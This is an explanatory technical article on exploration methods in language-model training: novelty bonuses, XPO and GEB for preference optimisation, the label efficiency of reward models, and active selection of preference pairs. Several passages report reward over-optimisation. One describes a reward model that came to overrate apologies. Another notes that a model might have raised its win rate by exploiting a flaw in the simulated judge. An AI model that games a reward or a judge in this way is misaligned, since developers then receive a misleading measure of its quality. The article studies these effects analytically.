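| GPU program on an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 μs | 1,161 μs |
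| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The first problem is to find how evenly one can spread the differences between two halves of a set of whole numbers. The previous best result by an AI system was 0.380924.

These gains come from the search and the training together. PUCT only chooses which solution the model starts from. The model still writes each new version by ordinary sampling, so the exploration bonus doesn't guide how it changes that solution.

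By October 2026, several groups were testing which part of such a system should learn. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to make the strategic decisions but does not train the larger model that writes the solutions. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to design the search procedure, which another model with 9 billion parameters carries out. Its result on the overlap problem, 0.380919, beats the best human result but not TTT-Discover's. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) trains no model. It instead keeps a growing memory of what worked, and concludes that this is more efficient than training.

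### Counting final answers

Counts can also be based on the final answer alone, regardless of the reasoning. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that even after many samples, models had given fewer than 50 different final answers per maths question on average, which a program can easily count.

They also found that ordinary training makes the model's answers less varied even on questions it has never solved, which is a reason to add a bonus. The model gave fewer different answers to these questions than the starting model did with the same number of samples. Unsolved questions produce no differences in reward, so the loss of variety came from the model becoming more certain about the questions it could solve.

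Their first bonus for an answer is

min(1, √(1/N))

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to the question. It starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 after four occurrences and 0.1 after a hundred. Song and colleagues multiplied it by 0.1 or 0.2 and added it to the advantage. The bonus changed only the probabilities of the reasoning, not of the answer itself, so the model could not earn it just by writing an unusual number at the end.

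This helped the models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve their test results. Song and colleagues suggest that the bonus rewards the models for returning to wrong answers too often. UCB1 revisits a slot machine because its payouts vary and one pull gives little information about the average. Repeating a wrong answer to a maths question gives no new information, because the answer is wrong every time.

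The method therefore subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times, nothing the fourth time and a penalty after that. If every answer in a group is correct, the method switches the bonus off, because it would otherwise penalize the model for consistently answering correctly.

Another version ignores history and penalizes each answer according to how many others in its group match it. If five of eight answers are "12", two are "15" and one is "20", their penalties are 4/8, 1/8 and 0. Because the two versions have different aims, a model could earn the historical bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times, or avoid the group penalty by giving the same eight different wrong answers in every group.

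The table shows average results on four sets of test problems at the end of training on competition questions:

| Training method | Llama 8B, one attempt | Llama 8B, pass@32 | Qwen 7B, one attempt | Qwen 7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

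The gains in pass@32 partly reflect how much GRPO had deteriorated by the end of training. At its best checkpoint, the Llama model trained with GRPO had a pass@32 of 47.4%, higher than any method's final result. The bonuses slowed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it, and stopping GRPO early would have preserved more. The improvement on single attempts is more convincing, because the count bonus minus a constant also had the highest peak score for both models.

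The method needs short answers that a program can compare. It can't count proofs or essays, where almost every answer is different.

### Novelty in a model's internal representations

For longer texts, one can measure how much an answer differs from earlier ones inside the model. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, take the numbers in the model's last layer at each token, average them over the answer and compress the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. The bonus is

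hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over the vectors of earlier answers, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

The formula works like a count in which similar answers count as partial repeats. Suppose λ = 1, all vectors have length 1, and ten earlier answers all point in the same direction. Another answer in that direction gets a bonus of 1/11, one at right angles to it gets 1, and one halfway between gets about 0.55. After n answers in the same direction, the bonus for another is 1/(1 + n). PUCT's bonus shrinks with visits by the same factor, but PUCT also multiplies it by a prior.

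Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. A model wrote a large pool of answers, and the method picked a varied selection for a program to check. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this improved checking efficiency by more than 50% over random selection on four benchmarks. The method doesn't save computing time, because the model still has to write the whole pool.

The selection helped strong models most and sometimes made weak ones worse, probably because a weak model's representations capture less of an answer's meaning. It also failed on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers register as novel but are no more likely to be correct. Combining a novelty bonus with a high temperature can therefore be worse than using the bonus alone.

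They then added the bonus to the reward in GRPO, comparing each answer only with others in its group. If seven of eight answers point the same way and λ = 1, each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth gets 1/2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way did as well on AIME 2024 with 80 attempts as the GRPO version did with 256. On the three benchmarks tested, it avoided the usual fall below the starting model when k, the number of attempts, was large. Its answers were also less likely under the starting model than GRPO's were, so training had moved it away from the answers the starting model tended to give.

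The post-training experiments used one model, and AIME has only 30 problems. The bonus also doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so the model can receive it repeatedly for the same set of different-looking mistakes.

### Optimism in preference learning

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a form of RLHF that needs no separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. If that policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), then the reward must be

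r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model's probabilities imply a reward for each answer. Training adjusts these probabilities until the implied rewards match people's choices. In online DPO, the updated model writes new pairs of answers for people to compare, and the process repeats.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that online DPO can take extremely long to find a good answer. Its example has only two answers, and the reference model gives the better one a tiny probability. With constant probability, online DPO remains clearly worse than the best policy for at least ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. This minimum is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

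Their method, XPO, changes one line of the algorithm. To the quantity that DPO minimises, it adds

α · Σ ln π(ỹ)

where the answers ỹ come from the reference model and α sets the strength. Minimising this term lowers the probability of the reference model's typical answers, unless people's choices support them. Other answers gain probability, so the model tries them and people get to compare them. This is a form of optimism: the model treats untested answers as good until the comparisons show otherwise. If the optimism is mistaken, the new comparisons correct it.

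XPO also takes one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from the reference model. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons it then needs depends on how varied the possible policies are, not on how well the reference model covers good answers. In the two-answer example, the exponential dependence on 1/β disappears. The guarantee assumes that the computer solves each training problem optimally, which probably gets harder as β falls. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

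### A bonus that cancels out

Several groups derived similar bonuses from a more general principle. When training the reward model, they also reward it for a high value of

max over π of [average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The idea is that the reward model will fit the comparisons but give the benefit of the doubt wherever they leave room. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this doesn't change the resulting policy at all. The argument has three steps:

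1. The maximum has a known solution. It equals β ln Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where the sum runs over all answers.
2. By the DPO formula, exp(r(y)/β) equals π(y)/π_ref(y), apart from a constant factor. Substituting this turns each term of the sum into π_ref(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y), which is just π(y).
3. These probabilities add up to 1 for every policy, and ln 1 = 0.

For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new policy gives them 50% each. The sum is 0.9 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5/0.1 = 1. Any other policy also gives 1, so the bonus is the same for every policy.

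Adding the same constant to every answer's reward raises the bonus, but it doesn't change the comparisons or the policy, because both depend only on differences between rewards.

When other measures of the distance between distributions replace the usual KL penalty, the bonus discourages exploration instead of cancelling out. With the Hellinger distance, the bonus reduces to the average of √(π/π_ref) over the reference model's answers. This average reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy is identical to the reference model, so the bonus pulls the policy back toward its starting point. In the example, the average is 0.89 for the 50–50 policy.

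The paper's abstract describes this pull for KL as well, but its proof shows no effect in either direction under the usual KL penalty. The methods people use in practice also avoid the problem. XPO and a similar method, SELM, lower the probability of the reference model's answers, so their bonus doesn't cancel. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and their criticism applies to the general principle rather than to XPO's algorithm.

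### Li and colleagues' correction

Li and colleagues define a bonus as optimistic if it raises an answer's probability more when earlier policies were less likely to produce that answer. That likelihood is hard to calculate, so they use the reference model's probability instead.

Their General Exploratory Bonus, or GEB, replaces the ratio π/π_ref in the faulty formula with a function u that falls as π rises. One choice is u = 2 − π. Under the usual KL penalty, the bonus then becomes, apart from constants,

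−Σ π_ref(y) · π(y)

This penalizes the policy for giving high probability to answers that are also likely under the reference model. Choosing u = 1 − ln π gives XPO's bonus, and u = 1/π gives a third version.

The table shows how strongly each bonus pushes on two answers that both have a current probability of 10%. The reference model gives one of them 40% and the other 0.1%. Values are comparable only within a row, because each bonus has its own scale.

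| Bonus | Push on the common answer | Push on the rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original principle, usual KL penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Original principle, Hellinger distance | +1 | +0.05 |
| Original principle, KL with its arguments swapped | +4 | +0.01 |
| GEB with u = 2 − π | −0.4 | −0.001 |
| XPO | −4 | −0.01 |

The third and last rows differ only in sign. Since probabilities add up to 1, greatly reducing the probability of common answers makes rare ones more likely.

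To test GEB, Li and colleagues trained two models in three rounds, with a reward model choosing between answers in place of people. They measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from:

| Method, with the usual KL penalty | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| GEB (three versions) | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

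The original principle scored exactly the same as DPO, as expected from the proof. With the Hellinger distance, it scored 71.5% for Mistral and 68.2% for Llama, below the 72.7% and 71.1% scored without a bonus. The three GEB versions scored 74.0–75.7% for Mistral and 71.7–73.3% for Llama.

GEB's advantage over DPO is small. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, most of the differences were statistically significant, but for Llama the version with u = 2 − π was not significantly better under any of the three distances. They also chose the best-performing bonus weight from several candidates, while plain DPO has no bonus weight to tune. GEB hardly made the wording of the answers more varied, with distinct four-word sequences making up 84.2–84.5% of the total, compared with 84.2% for DPO.

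The benefit was larger where good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took 17,000 maths problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve within two attempts. After training on the remaining 12,000, DPO averaged 56.9% pass@16 on three benchmarks, and the GEB versions averaged 61.9–62.8%. In a simulated bandit with 1,000 arms, where the starting policy almost never chose the best arm, DPO settled on a worse one, while all three GEB versions found the best. This fits the theory, since a bonus for rare answers helps little when the common ones are already good.

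### Why a prior helps in PUCT

PUCT's bonus also grows with the prior, so at first sight it seems to have the same fault. A move with a 40% prior starts with 400 times the bonus of a move with a 0.1% prior. When all moves have the same value, PUCT's visits become proportional to the priors, just as the faulty bonus is highest when the policy matches the reference model.

But PUCT divides each move's bonus by one plus the number of visits to that move. After 399 visits, the likely move's bonus is no larger than the bonus of the unlikely move, which the search has not yet tried. The faulty bonus is not divided by a visit count, and its weight stays the same throughout training.

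GEB doesn't count how often the model has given an answer either. If the model writes a once-rare answer a thousand times in the second round, the bonus still rewards it as unexplored, unless developers replace the reference model between rounds. Song and colleagues' bonus would have shrunk to about 3% of its initial size by then.

The prior also belongs in different places in the two kinds of system. PUCT always picks the move with the highest sum of value and bonus and never samples from the policy network, so the bonus is the only part of the formula that can steer it away from hundreds of pointless moves. A language model already uses its prior when it samples an answer, which keeps out most nonsense. A bonus that grows with the same probabilities applies the prior a second time and puts the rare answers it was meant to promote at a greater disadvantage.

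## The cost in preference data of sampling more widely in RLHF

An exploration bonus can lead a language model to unusual answers, but in RLHF someone still has to judge them. The LessWrong post's fourth claim is that a higher temperature would make RLHF data more varied, so the reward model would need more of it. Whether it would depends on how much the reward model can learn about other answers from a person's choice between two. In simple examples, more variety can double the number of choices the reward model needs or cut it by more than two-thirds.

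### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a reward r and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the softmax of the two rewards at a temperature of 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Developers train the reward model to make people's recorded choices, called labels, as probable as possible.

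### Kinds of answer with nothing in common

Suppose answers fall into separate kinds, and the reward of one kind gives no information about the others. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that with d kinds and n labels, the typical error of the best possible reward estimates is proportional to √(d/n), provided the rewards stay within a fixed range.

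If the kinds are about equally good and people compare random pairs, the typical error in the estimated gap between two kinds is about 2√(d/n), where d is the number of kinds and n is the number of labels. With 100 kinds and 10,000 labels, the error is 0.2, enough to make an even choice look like a 55–45 one. With 200 kinds it rises to 0.28, and bringing it back to 0.2 takes 20,000 labels. In this case the post is right that twice as many kinds need twice as many labels for the same accuracy.

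However, the narrower data set needs fewer comparisons partly because it leaves out 100 kinds of response. The reward model has no training data on those, even if it is accurate on the rest.

The error also depends on which pairs people compare. If they compared each of the 100 kinds only with its neighbours in a line, the same 10,000 labels would leave an error of about 2 in the gap between the two ends, ten times as large as with random pairs, because the errors add up along the line. Varied sampling can help by pairing very different answers.

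### Answers with shared features

Real reward models are neural networks that read the text, so a label for one answer also changes the rewards of similar answers. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the reward as a weighted sum of features that the network has already learned. The information that one label gives about a feature's weight is then

(difference in the feature)² × p(1 − p)

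Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information. After n labels, the standard error of the weight is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

For example, suppose the reward depends only on how complete an answer is, and the true weight is 1:

| Difference in completeness | Chance that people choose the more complete answer | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
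|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 6,800 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 2,000 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 910 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 88,000 |

If wider sampling increases the typical difference from 0.5 to 1, the reward model needs less than a third as many labels, which is the opposite of the post's claim. This happens for the same reason that points farther apart give a more accurate estimate of a line's slope.

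Wider sampling can also introduce new features. If every earlier answer was in formal English, the old labels contain no information about slang, and the reward model has another weight to learn. The number of labels needed then grows with the number of features, which is usually far smaller than the number of different answers.

### Choices that are too easy

The factor p(1 − p) is largest for an evenly matched pair, at 0.25. At a reward gap of 5, it falls to 0.0066, about 3% of the maximum. In the table, the large difference in completeness partly offsets this drop, but nothing offsets it for other features.

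If a developer wants to learn whether people prefer a formal tone, but one of the two answers is gibberish, nearly everyone will choose the readable answer, whatever its tone. The developer would need about 38 such labels to learn as much about tone as from one label on an evenly matched pair. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

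Statisticians have long known about this problem. According to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), people with limited resources often compare only items that are close enough that neither easily beats the other. Shah and colleagues proved that the worst-case error has no upper limit if reward gaps can be arbitrarily large, because a very small probability is hard to estimate from a limited number of choices.

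A high enough temperature will produce such pairs. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) sampled answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at temperatures of 0.7, 2 and 3, and a reward model scored them lower as the temperature rose. If both answers are gibberish, the choice may be close again, but it only shows which one people dislike less.

The answers in ordinary pairs could differ considerably more before most choices between them became obvious. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports that its simulated person, judging the same pair twice, made the same choice about 62% of the time on average. If p is the probability of choosing the first answer, two independent choices disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) was 0.19, or 76% of its maximum.

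The post's claim therefore holds if a higher temperature mainly adds unrelated kinds of answer, or so much nonsense that most choices are easy. The opposite is true if the answers remain sensible and vary more in the same qualities. A moderate increase in temperature seems more likely to have the second effect, but none of these studies measured how many labels a reward model needs at each temperature.

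### The cost of sampling too narrowly

A reward model can be accurate on the answers in its training data and badly wrong about others. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward any answers the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If few ordinary answers contain an apology, such a mistake hardly affects the reward model's average accuracy, but training can make apologies common in the language model's answers.

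Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without collecting new human labels. They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they sampled n answers and kept the one the small model liked best, the large model's score closely followed

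R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and declines after that.

More labels led to higher scores and less of this over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times brought no improvement.

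The pattern also occurs with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising and reached 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

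Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a given number of labels allows a model to move. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of rewards among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting model, M is the number of labels, and p here is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, up to 300,000 labels, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A formula of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

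The logarithm comes from selecting the best of a limited number of answers. M labels involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. An answer that appears in no comparison has average expected reward in this model, so moving toward it gains nothing.

By the formula, the limit with 100,000 labels and p = 1% is 3.90σ if K is large enough. If wider sampling spreads the labels over twice as many answers, only half as many labels are relevant to each question, and the limit falls by 5% to 3.72σ. Recovering that loss takes 200,000 labels. The post's claim can therefore be true even if ignoring it does little harm. However, the bound describes the best case and treats each answer's reward as independent, so it leaves out both the benefit of shared features and the damage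 from a badly trained reward model.

Developers can also collect new labels as the language model changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before.

### How Llama 2's developers collected choices

Meta's developers used both varied sampling and fresh labels for their Llama 2 chat models. Each annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two answers (*Llama 2*, 2023). To make the answers more diverse, the developers took them from two variants of the model and varied the temperature.

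Meta collected 1,418,091 human choices between pairs of answers for Llama 2, in weekly batches. As the language model improved, its answers became less like those the reward model had trained on, which Meta warns can quickly make a reward model less accurate. Meta therefore collected choices between the newest model's answers before each new round of training.

Annotators also rated how much better the chosen answer was. The reward model for helpfulness predicted their choices much more accurately when the difference was clear:

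| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Annotators also agreed with each other more often when the answers were more distinct. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so the rate of disagreement on close pairs reveals the size of the gap. Real annotators may disagree because their tastes differ or they decide carelessly, so a reward model may learn less from close pairs than the formula implies. This would strengthen the case for more varied answers.

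The developers found that narrow data also harmed the language model's own training. Up to the third version, they trained each new model only on the best answers from the version before it, and the third version became worse at writing rhymes. They report that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed such problems.

They also found that the best sampling temperature changed during training. When the reward model picked the best of 10 to 100 answers from a model trained with RLHF, a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best. But they varied models and temperatures together when collecting preference data, so their results don't show how much the temperature contributed.

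### Choosing which answers to label

A developer can sample many answers and pay people to compare only the most useful pairs.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this with Gemini Nano, a small Google model, which wrote 100 answers to each prompt. A selection method picked two, and a simulated person based on the larger Gemini Pro chose between them. Gemini Nano never changed. To measure progress, they had the learned reward model pick the best of 100 new answers and then estimated how often the simulated person would prefer it to an ordinary answer.

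They compared four ways to pick the pair:

- Passive exploration takes two random answers.
- Boltzmann exploration draws two answers from a softmax over their predicted rewards.
- Infomax uses an ensemble, here ten small networks trained on the same labels, and takes the pair for which their predictions of the choice vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a network from the ensemble at random and takes its favourite answer, then repeats this until it has a different second answer.

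Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the result of 30,000 passively chosen pairs with about a tenth as many labels. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax gathers information whether or not it is useful, for example by refining the reward estimate for an answer already known to be poor.

The Boltzmann results come closest to testing the post's claim. Low temperatures worked best, and as the temperature rises this method turns into passive exploration, which needed many more labels. But this temperature applies to the predicted rewards of finished answers, not to tokens, and all four methods chose from the same kind of pool. The experiment therefore shows that choosing pairs at random requires more labels, but it doesn't test whether a more varied pool of answers would too.

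### Ten times fewer labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2026) reported a similar saving with a language model that learned as the labels arrived. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one label per prompt. The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. To vary the answers, the model sampled each token from its five most probable options.

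They compared four versions of RLHF:

| Version | Source of the answers | Pair for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | A model updated after every 64 labels | Random pair from 16 answers |
| Information-directed | A model updated after every 64 labels | The pair from 16 answers with the most disagreement in the ensemble |

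The information-directed version adds an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model, increasing its parameter count by less than 5%. For each of the 120 possible pairs, every network predicts the probability that a person will prefer the first answer. The pair whose predictions have the highest variance across the networks goes to the simulated person.

For example, if half of the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all of them predict 99%, the choice is obvious and the variance is zero. The variance is also zero if all of them predict 50%. The choice is then a toss-up, but their predictions are the same, so a label would do little to settle which network is right.

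One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them would show which judgement people thought was correct.

The information-directed version used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work achieved gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. Dwaracherla and colleagues reported their tenfold saving for a reward model alone, with a fixed language model.

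The new tenfold gain combines online updating with better pair selection. The online and information-directed versions both sample 16 answers and train in nearly the same way, so the difference between their results is mostly due to pair selection. Asghari and colleagues plot both versions and describe the gain from each step as enormous, but give a number only for the combined gain.

Online updating involves more than one change. The offline version trains its language model on random pairs of answers, while the online version also uses the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The online version also adds a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to an answer's training signal, which is normally its predicted chance of winning minus one half. Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed.

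The information-directed version picks pairs by essentially the same rule as infomax, which did poorly in the long run in the 2024 experiment. Perhaps this is because the 2024 language model never changed, so its pool always contained many poor answers that infomax could keep learning about. In the new experiment, the model improves with every batch, so fewer labels go to answers it would no longer give.

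The 1,000-fold gain also mentioned in the abstract, with a million labels as effective as a billion, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve in which the rate of lost comparisons falls as a power of the number of labels, then extended it from the experiment's 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times as many. A small error in the fitted power would greatly change the estimated gain.

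The choices also came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It samples choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learning algorithm also assumes but real people may not follow. The same simulator judged the final answers, so the language model could have raised its win rate by exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

### When random pairs do as well

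Selecting preference pairs doesn't always work better than drawing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and other AI models as judges. Selection improved win rates little or not at all over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

They suggest that a modern model's answers are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well, but their selection rule may be part of the reason. They first picked the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in predicted reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the outcomes of these pairs are the easiest to predict. Asghari and colleagues instead looked for pairs on which their ensemble's predictions differed.

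Selecting preference pairs did help in one unstable setting. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, random pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one of the judges and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the score changed by less than half a point.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on three language models, using existing reward models as annotators. The best rules favoured pairs that differed in many features but had an uncertain outcome, consistent with the formula for information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a further, smaller gain over one such rule. But *ActiveDPO* (2025) found that different language models benefit from different pairs, so a data set chosen for one model may not suit another. It also predicts that the selection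 method will matter little when the labels are very noisy, as human labels can be.

### The price of feedback

More varied exploration requires different resources in different systems. In Go, the rules determine the result of every game, so no one has to judge it. In RLVR, someone has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but each further attempt takes only computing time. In RLHF, each new label takes a person's time. If each of Llama 2's comparisons took two minutes, the whole set took about 47,000 hours, and a tenth as many comparisons would have taken about 4,700.

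In a comment under *Planning in LLMs*, the writer Gwern suggests asking of any system that trains on its own output, "where does improvement come from?" He says a Go program can compute new data, but a language model that retrains on its own best answers learns nothing new about the world. It only gets faster at reaching answers it could already work out, and he says these gains stop after two or three rounds.

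In RLHF, a higher temperature produces more answers for the reward model to score, but it adds no information about what people want, because that information comes from the preference labels.

Gwern thinks the main missing part is "the active selection of new data". He imagines a language model that works through a large tree of arguments, finds the uncertain premise that would change the most conclusions, and asks a person about it. Its questions might seem absurd, such as whether a box of nails would beat a bowl of jelly in a fight, but each answer would settle many other questions.

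Asghari and colleagues' method is a modest version of this, since it uses computation to pick one useful pair out of 120 for a person to compare. A wider range of answers gives the method more to choose from without requiring more labels. But the ensemble can only find mistakes on which its networks disagree. All 100 networks build on the same underlying model, so they can share a mistake without any disagreement to flag it for a person to judge.
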